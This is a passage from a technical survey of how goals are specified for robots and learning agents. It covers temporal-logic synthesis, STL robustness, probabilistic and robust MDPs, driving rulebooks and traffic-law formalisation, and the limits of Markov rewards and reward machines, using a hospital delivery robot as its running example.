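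The new algorithm was about ten times slower than slugs on these mazes, although in theory it is no slower, since its number of steps still grows with the square of the number of states. With 20 rows, slugs took 21 seconds to find a policy with 64 states, and the new algorithm took 201 seconds to find one with 5,799. But the policy from slugs worked by blocking the obstacle, as it did in every version of the maze where blocking was possible. When Majumdar and colleagues made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump over the robot, slugs took 37 seconds on a maze of the same size and the new algorithm took 163.

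The repair covers only what the model includes. If the model omits the obstacle's need to recharge in one corner before visiting the next, the robot may leave the obstacle a route it cannot use. Likewise, a hospital robot could keep clear of the door and still block the porter coming to open it.

### Doing one's best without a guarantee

An assumption such as G F o may be false, in which case a policy that depends on it has no guarantee. Best-effort synthesis has a weaker requirement. An agent that cannot guarantee its task should at least avoid strategies that prevent it from succeeding (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023, *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*).

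More exactly, a best-effort policy does as well as possible from every point it can reach. If some policy could guarantee the goal from there, this one does, and if success is possible but not certain, this one keeps it possible. The table applies the definition to a loaded robot in the hallway, without any assumption about the far door:

| Behaviour | Best effort? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wait clear of the far door and go through once it opens | yes | Success stays possible, and is certain once the door is open |
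| Take the near door if the far door is closed | yes | It may lead to the ward |
| Take the near door even if the far door is open | no | The far door would guarantee success |
| Park against the far door forever | no | Success is impossible |

The definition is weak. In the second row, it counts waiting and risking the corridor as equally good because it omits the last of Zhao's three conditions for trying one's best, which is that the robot avoids losing its chance of success whenever it can.

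*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves that a best-effort policy always exists. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) adds that if some policy guarantees the goal, the best-effort policies are exactly the policies that guarantee it. For goals in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, best-effort synthesis is in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis.

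When an agent has several goals and cannot guarantee all of them, the designer has to decide what counts as best. Cao and colleagues describe a robot that should visit five rooms. One path always leads to Room 1. On the other, a switch outside the robot's control sends it either towards Rooms 2 and 3 or towards Rooms 4 and 5. The first path is better if the designer wants to know in advance which rooms the robot will visit, and the second is better if the designer wants it to visit as many as possible.

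The number of rooms the robot can guarantee to visit may also rise along the way. Suppose the switch sends it to Room 2, and from there it can go either to Room 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5. A policy that only maximizes the number guaranteed at the start may choose Room 3, because that meets the original guarantee of two rooms. Cao and colleagues' incremental version recalculates after every event and goes to Rooms 4 and 5, for a total of three. Their programs solved a large fraction of benchmark problems adapted from the annual synthesis competition, and the incremental version took little extra time.

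### New goals during a run

Hospital staff make requests throughout the day. Suppose the robot has collected the medicine and is in the hallway when a nurse asks it to fetch linen from the dock as well. If it starts again with a policy for both tasks, it will drive back to the pharmacy, because only visits after the restart count towards F (p ∧ F w).

In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) solve this by keeping the automaton of the old goal in its current state, here "loaded". They build an automaton only for the new goal, combine the two and solve the game from the present position. Under the resulting policy, the robot finishes the delivery from where it is and also fetches the linen. If no such policy exists, the program reports a conflict.

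The program that keeps its automata was compared with one that rewrites the old goals to express what remains of them, then builds a new automaton for all the goals, old and new. The tests used four families of problems, such as driving between towns with tyres that may go flat. Each program received new goals one at a time and had an hour for each problem. Of 1,230 goals, the program that kept its automata added 892 and the other added 692. The first was often ten or more times faster.

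De Giacomo and colleagues note that doubly exponential growth is rare in practice, but building the automaton remains the bottleneck. In problems involving a binary counter, the better program added 19 of 30 goals with eight bits, but with nine it ran out of time before adding any. In the driving problems, it added all 30 goals with four locations but only 12 with ten, because the laptop ran out of memory.

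The program detects conflicts between goals but doesn't resolve them. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest ranking the goals by priority and keeping the most important ones that the agent can guarantee together. Finding the largest compatible set could require solving a separate synthesis problem for each of exponentially many combinations.

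## Specifications with margins, probabilities and priorities

A formula in linear temporal logic is either true or false of a run. If the hospital robot must always stay at least 0.5 m away from people, the formula treats passing a patient at 0.51 m the same as passing at 3 m, and coming within 0.49 m the same as hitting the patient. A yes-or-no answer is also little help when no policy can guarantee the formula, or when two requirements conflict and the robot has to break one. Engineers therefore add margins, probabilities or priorities to their specifications, and sometimes all three.

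### Signal temporal logic

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. It replaces atomic propositions with inequalities about measured quantities, and its operators can have time limits. If x is the distance to the nearest person and y the distance to a patient's bed, both in metres, then

G (x ≥ 0.5) ∧ F (y ≤ 0.2)

requires the robot to keep its distance from people and to come within 0.2 m of the bed at some point. Writing F[0,60] instead of F would give it 60 seconds to get there.

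Each STL formula also has a robustness, a number that says by what margin a run satisfies or violates it. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the standard definition, which builds the number up from the parts of the formula:

- For an inequality, it is the amount by which the inequality holds, so x ≥ 0.5 has robustness x − 0.5.
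- For ¬φ, it is the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of the two values, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- For G φ, it is the smallest value that φ takes at any step, and for F φ the largest.

A positive result means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it doesn't. Here is a run with four steps:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
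| Distance to the person, x | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| x − 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | **0.1** | 0.4 |
| Distance to the bed, y | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 − y | −2.8 | −1.3 | −0.3 | **0.15** |

The "always" part takes the minimum of its row, 0.1, and the "eventually" part takes the maximum of its row, 0.15. The conjunction takes the smaller of these, so the robustness is 0.1. The run would still satisfy the formula if every distance in the table were wrong by up to 0.1 m, but this margin doesn't protect against a sensor that fails to detect the person.

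### What the minimum hides

A robot that stays 0.6 m from the person at every step also gets 0.1, even though it crowds them throughout. Stopping closer to the bed wouldn't change the score either, because only the worst moment counts. Halder and colleagues give a driving example in which a car has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. Two possible paths cross the lane boundary by the same distance, but the car returns to its lane on only one of them. Both have the same robustness for "always stay in the lane".

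Averaging over time would separate these two paths, but the measures that do this also average over the parts of a conjunction. If a run violates one requirement by 100 and satisfies another by 0.1, one such measure returns about −50, half the size of the actual violation. Halder and colleagues keep the minimum and maximum but change the score of each inequality so that it combines the size of a violation with how long it lasts. A weight sets the balance between the two, and raising it shifts the planner from mainly limiting how far the car strays to mainly limiting how long it does so.

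The score also depends on the units. If a robot is 0.05 metres per second below its speed limit and its distance margin from the person is 0.1 metres, the speed margin is the smaller number and determines the score. In kilometres per hour, the same speed margin is 0.18, so the distance margin determines the score instead.

### Steering by the margin, and searching for failures

A controller can choose between trajectories by looking for the one with the highest robustness score. This optimization is hard because the minimum and maximum in the score can abruptly switch which moment it depends on. Exact methods encode these switches as yes-or-no variables, and the computation can grow exponentially with their number. Other methods replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, which is easier to optimize but slightly changes the problem. Halder and colleagues use a sampling program that tries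 many random variations of a trajectory, shifts towards the better ones and repeats. Researchers also use robustness as a reward for learning agents.

A controller accounts only for what falls within its planning horizon. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck shortly before a sign that bans overtaking. The score stays good until the sign comes within the horizon, and by then the car may not have room to finish overtaking or drop back.

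Testers use the same number to search for failures. They vary the conditions of a simulated run, such as when a patient steps into the hallway, and look for the lowest robustness. A run that scores 0.1 is closer to failure than one that scores 0.4, so the search continues from the lower-scoring run until it finds a negative score, which means the run violated the specification. Yes-or-no answers can't guide the search this way because they don't show which passing runs came closer to failing. Even with robustness scores, the search may miss a violation.

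### The probability of satisfying a formula

The synthesis game ignored how likely the near door was to lead into the surgical corridor. In a Markov decision process this matters, and the objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

Pr^π(φ)

the probability that a run under π satisfies φ. If the near door is the only way in and the robot gets one attempt, the maximum is 0.98 when the door leads to the corridor one time in fifty, and 0.5 when it does so one time in two.

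The method again combines the model with a deterministic automaton for the formula. For a task that ends, such as a delivery, the program rates each action by averaging the best probabilities of success in the states it might lead to, weighted by their likelihood. The best probability in the current state is the highest of these averages. The earlier equation x = 0.90 + 0.08x was a small case of this. For a task that never ends, such as G F d ("keep returning to the dock"), the program first looks for groups of states in which the robot can stay forever while satisfying the formula with probability 1. It then maximizes the probability of reaching one of these groups.

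A hospital may want to set a minimum probability instead of asking for the maximum. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson's probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), from 1994, does this by replacing the "on every path" and "on some path" of CTL with an operator P that has a threshold. For example,

P≥0.97 [¬c U w]

means that the robot reaches the ward without first entering the corridor with probability at least 0.97. The robot in the earlier example meets this, since its probability was 0.978. Thresholds can be nested, so P≥0.9 [F (w ∧ P≥0.99 [F d])] requires a 90% chance of reaching the ward in a state from which the robot has a 99% chance of getting back to its dock.

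P≥1 is also weaker than "on every path". For example, when a robot keeps trying to get past a trolley, P≥1 [F w] can be true even though A F w is false, because endless blocking is possible but has probability zero.

### When the probabilities are only known within ranges

Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from data, so they know them only roughly. A robust Markov decision process replaces each exact probability distribution with a set of possible ones. The robot picks an action, and then an imagined opponent picks the distribution from the set that is worst for the robot. The value is

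max over π of min over τ of Pr^(π,τ)(φ)

where τ stands for the opponent's choices.

Suppose each attempt to reach the ward succeeds with a probability a between 0.86 and 0.94 and leads into the corridor with a probability c between 0.01 and 0.04. Otherwise the robot is stuck and tries again. The robot eventually succeeds with probability a / (a + c). In the worst case this is 0.86 / 0.90, or about 0.956, so the robot no longer meets the threshold of 0.97.

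The ranges can also change which action is best. If the estimate for the lift is 0.98 but the true value could be as low as 0.90, while the ramp is certain to be between 0.94 and 0.96, a robot that plans for the worst case takes the ramp. The usual model lets the opponent choose values separately for every state and action, which can be too pessimistic because it allows them all to be at their worst at once.

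*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the exact value for any LTL formula when linear inequalities describe the sets. It also proves that the robot has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state, where the state includes that of the automaton. The program starts with any policy and keeps improving it. Usually it switches to an action with a better worst-case value, but this is not enough for tasks that never end. Suppose the robot should keep returning to the ward, and its current policy is to leave the ward and wait in the hallway forever. Both places have value 0 under this policy, so driving from the hallway to the ward doesn't look like an improvement. The program therefore also checks whether the robot could succeed with certainty by moving among states of equal value, and here it finds that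 the robot can.

The alternative is to turn the problem into an ordinary game in which the opponent picks a corner of each set, but a set can have exponentially many corners. In tests with a two-minute limit where each action had many possible outcomes, Asadi and colleagues solved problems about ten times larger than the game method could. The game method was about ten times faster on a grid world with at most three outcomes per action.

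All this assumes that the robot knows which state it is in. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the robot sees only part of the state, no algorithm can decide in general whether the robot can reach a target with at least a given probability. An algorithm can still decide whether the robot can succeed on every possible run, but this takes exponential time.

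### Rulebooks

Sometimes every available action breaks some rule. Censi and others at the self-driving car company nuTonomy developed rulebooks for this case. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and larger the worse the violation. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, the paper suggests the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone at least slows down as much as possible.

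A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. The ranking can be incomplete. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), which extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, gives the example of a rulebook that doesn't rank the safety of property against the safety of animals.

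Censi and colleagues work through a conflict in which an obstacle partly blocks a car's lane:

| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second |
| c | no | yes | no | third |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

The rule against blocked paths ranks highest and the preference for short paths lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and neither outranks the other. Path a is worse than all the others, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, because b violates clearance and c violates lane keeping, so the planner may choose either. Path b is best if the specifier ranks lane keeping above clearance, and c is best if clearance ranks higher. Censi and colleagues ran their planner with both rankings, and it chose the best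 path each time.

A rulebook can also specify what the hospital robot should do when a cleaner has closed the hallway. If the ban on the surgical corridor outranks punctuality, the robot waits, all day if necessary, because under a strict ranking no delay justifies even one second in the corridor.

In another of their experiments, the car's choice depends on how collisions are ranked. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and it can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If avoiding collisions for which it would be at fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving against the traffic, at a higher speed but without being to blame. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices,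 and that rankings concerning safety and liability belong in regulations that follow public debate.

Strict rankings are also very sensitive to small differences. Halder and colleagues compare two trajectories whose violations of a higher and a lower rule are (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first counts as better because it violates the higher rule by 0.001 less, even though it violates the lower rule fifty times as much. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into a few grades of severity, so that nearly equal ones count as ties and the choice depends on the lower rule. The grades for all the rules can also be combined into a single number, which an ordinary optimizer can minimize. The highest-ranked rule supplies the leading binary digits. In their example with the broken-down vehicle, the best path scores 5 and the only one with a collision scores 48.

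Censi and colleagues reported that their production code used about 15 rules, and estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would require about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". A single ranking of rules may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts rules into groups, such as road compliance and passenger comfort, whose ranking can change with the driving context.

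### Traffic law as formulas

Traffic laws contain phrases such as "a safe distance", which an autonomous car has to interpret while driving, whereas a court can do so afterwards. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) used a theorem prover to replace such phrases with exact conditions and generate a monitor from those conditions.

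Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did this for German motorways. They collected rules from statutes and court decisions, restated them in exact prose that lawyers could check, and only then wrote formulas. They used metric temporal logic, which has time limits like STL but yes-or-no propositions like LTL. In simplified form, the rule on distance is

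G ((same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ ¬ recent cut-in) → safe distance)

where "recent" means within the last three seconds, so a driver has time to fall back after someone cuts in. The safe distance is

v² / 2b − v′² / 2b′ + vt

where v and b are the speed and maximum braking of the car behind, v′ and b′ are those of the car in front, and t is the reaction time. With their values (b = 10 and b′ = 10.5 metres per second squared, t = 0.3 seconds), two cars at 108 km/h need a gap of only about 11 metres.

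Maierhofer and colleagues checked the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long. About 63% kept a safe distance, 78% obeyed the speed limit, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The safe-distance rule assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a person. With a reaction time of one second, the required gap at 108 km/h would be 32 metres, and fewer drivers would have met it. An automated car that follows the rule will therefore drive differently from many of the people around it, though the researchers expect its faster reactions to let it fit in with the traffic.

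*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a follow-up on junctions by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, requires drivers at a stop sign to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied, most of them because they never passed a stop sign. The rest rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. A yes-or-no formula treats these drivers the same as someone who crosses on red at full speed, but a margin would distinguish them.

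### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed a different set of rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), based on a driver's duty of care instead of any country's traffic law. RSS defines a minimum distance lengthwise and another sideways, and a situation is dangerous only if two cars are closer than both minimums. Each car must then make a "proper response", such as braking. If all cars comply, there should be no accidents.

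The lengthwise distance assumes that the car behind keeps accelerating during its response time ρ and then brakes only gently, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v′² / 2b′

For the same two cars at 108 km/h, with ρ = 1 second, acceleration a = 2 m/s², gentle braking b = 4 m/s² and hard braking b′ = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is now about 103 metres instead of 11. The distance the guarantee requires depends mostly on these numbers, and *SafeCast* (2025) estimates the limits on acceleration and braking from how vehicles have actually moved.

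Large safety distances are sensible for a guarantee but a nuisance in testing, because they class many situations as dangerous even when a crash is easy to avoid. *ScenePilot* (2026) therefore replaces them with distances based on what is physically possible, and searches for scenarios in which a car could avoid a crash but the driving program under test doesn't.

RSS also covers blame. Under its rule, a car that made the proper response is not responsible for a collision. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that this rule gives the wrong result when a car helps someone else by departing from the proper response.

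### Testing automated cars against the law

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, monitored 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. 85% of the systems illegally crossed lane markings, such as double solid lines, and more than half failed to yield to emergency vehicles, pedestrians or others with priority. These rates don't carry over to everyday driving, but they show which rules the systems could not reliably follow. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects, with no record of who has priority. Their monitor used requirements that a language model had derived from the law, because writing formulas takes experts a lot of work and the formulas need updating whenever the law changes.

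*TrafficSignBench* (2026) notes that a planner can score almost perfectly on conventional driving benchmarks while systematically breaking traffic rules. The paper's main score requires a car both to obey the sign and to reach its destination.

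## Reward functions as specifications

Designers of agents that learn by trial and error usually write a reward function rather than a formula or a plan. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. In 2004, Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

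*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the hypothesis by separating a task from the way a designer conveys it to the agent. The designer may think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of events, and then looks for a reward function that conveys it. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if it gives them all the same value and every other policy a lower one.

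They consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and only Markov rewards, which depend on just the latest state, action and next state. Most learning algorithms assume rewards of this kind.

### An either-or task

Suppose the hospital robot makes one delivery every morning and one every evening, and can use the north or the south hallway for each. To spread the wear on the floors, the hospital wants it to use one hallway in the morning and the other in the evening, and doesn't mind which is which. The state records only whether it is morning or evening. There are four policies, NN, NS, SN and SS, where the first letter is the morning's hallway. Only NS and SN are acceptable.

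Let r(morning, N) be the reward for using the north hallway in the morning, and so on. For a robot that starts in the morning, the value of NS is

V(NS) = (r(morning, N) + γ r(evening, S)) / (1 − γ²)

and the other three values have the same form. Adding V(NS) to V(SN) uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding V(NN) to V(SS). Therefore

V(NS) + V(SN) = V(NN) + V(SS)

Suppose some reward function makes NS and SN optimal, with value v. Then the right-hand side is 2v. Neither NN nor SS can be worth more than v, so each is worth exactly v. So any Markov reward that makes the two good policies optimal also makes the two bad ones optimal.

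Abel and colleagues prove this for an abstract environment with two states and two actions, and show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't change the result. If both actions are optimal in each state, every combination of them is optimal.

Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is just the robot's position. If the robot can start anywhere, all four directions would have to be optimal in every cell, so any zigzag would be optimal too. If it always starts in the same cell, a reward still can't express the task, because policies that differ only in cells the robot never visits have the same value. No reward can therefore rank "always go north" above a policy that goes north only in the cells the robot reaches.

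Some tasks fail only because the acceptable policies have to tie. Suppose the robot should use the south hallway at least once a day, so that NN is the only bad policy. If the other three tie, the equation above forces NN to tie with them. A reward of 1 for every trip through the south hallway puts all three above NN, which is enough if the hospital doesn't mind that the reward favours SS. Abel and colleagues also study this looser standard, where acceptable policies only have to score higher than unacceptable ones, and more tasks meet it.

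### Finding a reward function, if there is one

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a reward function for a task or shows that none exists. For each policy, it computes how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, discounting later occasions. These numbers don't depend on the rewards, and the policy's value is the sum of each number times the reward for that state and action. Requiring one policy to be worth more than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a linear program can solve all the inequalities together.

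The program runs in polynomial time, even though the number of unacceptable policies can be exponential in the number of states, because it includes only those that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements that each change the policy in one state. The series has to pass through one of these single-state variants, so if they are all worse than the acceptable policies, the starting policy is worse too.

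The experiment ran the algorithm on small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that expressed them, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a hospital would run into this problem.

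A reward function that works in one building may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that even if a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe a class of such tasks, which concern what the agent could do. One is that the agent should always be able to return to where it started, which for the hospital robot is A G E F d. In any one building, a designer can list the places from which the robot cannot get back to its dock and penalize each. But the list is different in another building, and drawing it up requires the kind of knowledge the robot was supposed to learn.

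### When a single number is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences over histories of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories, instead of preferences over policies. Four of their five conditions are the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility:

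- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if B is between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a goal satisfies these, every history has a utility, and one could simply reward each step with the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on the whole history. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. They prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r and discount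 factors γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history h with step t in front of it. The discount factor may vary from step to step. They also provide the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

The either-or task breaks the fifth axiom because the choice of hallway in the morning reverses the preference for the evening, and a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a preference but not reverse it. An evening in the south hallway is better than one in the north after a morning in the north hallway, but worse after a morning in the south hallway.

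The designer can fix this by adding to the state a record of which hallway the robot used last, then giving a reward of 1 for using the other one. This reward is Markov, and only robots that alternate hallways earn the most reward. Policies that differ only in grid cells the robot never visits produce the same histories, and Bowling and colleagues don't count a preference between such policies as a goal.

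A richer state doesn't help with goals that break completeness, independence or continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that cannot be compared or measured on one scale. Rulebooks contain such goals on purpose. A rulebook that leaves two rules unranked violates completeness. A strict ranking violates continuity, because avoiding a delay never justifies even a tiny chance of entering the surgical corridor.

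Limits on averages violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. Suppose the hospital wants as many deliveries as possible with at most one complaint a day on average. A careful policy makes 8 deliveries a day and causes 1 complaint, while a fast one makes 10 and causes 2. The fast policy exceeds the limit, so the careful one is better. If each is mixed half and half with a slow policy that makes 5 deliveries and causes no complaints, the careful mixture averages 6.5 deliveries and 0.5 complaints, and the fast mixture averages 7.5 deliveries and 1 complaint. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the fast one is better.

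### Several objectives, and risk

Skalse and Abate ask when a designer with several reward functions, say for speed and for energy use, can replace them with one. They require the single reward to rank all policies as the designer does. Requiring it only to make one particular policy optimal would be too weak, since the designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do. The designer would have to know the policy already, and the reward would be a plan for the agent to follow. The full ranking also matters because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

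A single reward function can replace several objectives only if the designer's ranking of policies comes from a weighted sum of those objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, the replacement fails for strict priorities, for maximizing the worst of several scores, for counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and for maximizing one score once another has reached a minimum.

Ordinary rewards are also risk-neutral. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability, but an agent maximizing expected reward would choose the gamble because it averages 5.5. Economists model the designer's caution by transforming the total with a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the transformed total if the discount factor is at least 0.5. In that case, if two Markov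 rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, their totals can differ only by a scale factor and a constant.

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those that cannot happen in a given building. Skalse and Abate note that a designer can get around the theorem where each state can be reached in only one way, because the state then reveals everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which a richer state helps. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the penalty for variance is large enough, the agent should choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. It can only do this if its state includes the first number.

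### Reward machines

Reward machines enrich the state in a systematic way. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one as a finite automaton that reads which atomic propositions are true at each step, changes state accordingly and determines the reward. In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. A machine for the hospital robot's delivery looks much the same. Each entry gives the next machine state and the reward:

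| Machine state | At the pharmacy | At the ward | In the corridor | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | loaded, 0 | empty, 0 | end, 0 | empty, 0 |
| loaded | loaded, 0 | end, 1 | end, 0 | loaded, 0 |

The reward for arriving at the ward is 1 or 0 depending on whether the robot has been to the pharmacy, so the reward is Markov if the state combines the robot's position with the machine state, but not if the state is the position alone. For a robot that should deliver all day, the designer changes "end, 1" to "empty, 1".

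This machine is nearly the automaton from the synthesis example with numbers attached, but here the robot has no dynamics model and must learn by trial and error. Usually a learning agent sees only the numbers its reward function returns. Toro Icarte and colleagues also give it the machine, so it can learn more from each step. When the robot drives to the ward empty and gets nothing, it can look up that it would have received 1 if it had been loaded, and learn from that too.

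A machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can distinguish histories that fit different regular expressions, but it cannot count without limit, so it cannot, for example, base the reward on the total number of times the robot has visited the ward. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) covers agents that don't know in advance what the reward depends on. An agent might get a reward for serving food only if it has washed its hands and touched nothing dirty since. The paper's algorithms learn an automaton for such conditions from experience and add the automaton's state to the agent's state.

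A robot that gets a reward only at the ward may wander for a long time before reaching it, so designers often add bonuses along the way. These bonuses can change the task. Suppose the robot gets 0.5 every time it arrives at the pharmacy, the ward is two steps from there, and γ = 0.9. Counting from the first bonus, a delivery is worth 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. Shuttling between the pharmacy and the hallway forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63, so the robot never delivers anything.

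In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that adding a bonus to a robot's reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the robot moves from state s to state s′, Φ gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor. The bonus for entering a state is then cancelled when the robot leaves it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. In their view, reward numbers are a notation for a ranking of policies, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

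### Formulas and rewards compared

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. For every pair, they proved whether one can produce all the rankings of policies that the other can. LTL, reward machines and limit-average rewards, which count the average reward per step in the long run, can each express something that the other two cannot. The table gives one limitation of each:

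| Language | Value of a policy | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | Probability that the formula is true | Three fixed routes, each strictly better than the next |
| Reward machines | Expected discounted reward | Never entering the corridor is best, and any risk of entering it, however small, is equally bad |
| Limit-average rewards | Average reward per step in the long run | One of two policies is better because of what happens in the first week |

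The second row is about sudden jumps in the probability of satisfying a specification. Suppose a robot enters the corridor with probability 0.0001 at each step. It is certain to enter eventually, so it satisfies G ¬c with probability 0, the same as a robot that drives straight in. With a penalty of 1 for each entry and γ = 0.99, its expected loss is about 0.01, and this loss falls smoothly to zero as the risk does. A hospital may well want a specification less strict than LTL but stricter than the discounted reward here.

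The comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state. It also leaves out how hard each kind of objective is to optimize, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimize the most expressive ones in general.

### Turning a formula into a reward

To train an agent on a formula, designers usually build an automaton for it, add the automaton's state to the agent's state and give a reward when the automaton accepts. For a task that ends, a reward of 1 for success makes the expected reward equal to the probability of success if there is no discounting. But standard learning algorithms rely on discounting to converge, and discounting changes the task that the reward specifies.

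Suppose one route gets the robot to the ward in 2 steps with probability 0.9, and another gets it there for certain in 20. With γ = 0.99, the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.99² ≈ 0.88 and the safe one is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the robot takes the risky route. It takes the safe route only if γ is above about 0.994. This threshold depends on how long and how reliable the routes are, which the robot doesn't know when it starts to learn.

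*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) notes that translations of more general formulas have the same weakness. It also cites a 2022 proof by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that no translation of "reach the goal" into discounted rewards always preserves the best policy.

### What an agent can be sure to learn

The difficulty extends beyond translation. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) examine which formulas an agent can learn, by any method, with a standard guarantee. For any ε and δ, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. This must hold in every environment, and the number of steps the agent needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

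They prove that this is possible if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Reach the ward within 100 steps" is finitary, but F w and G ¬c are not.

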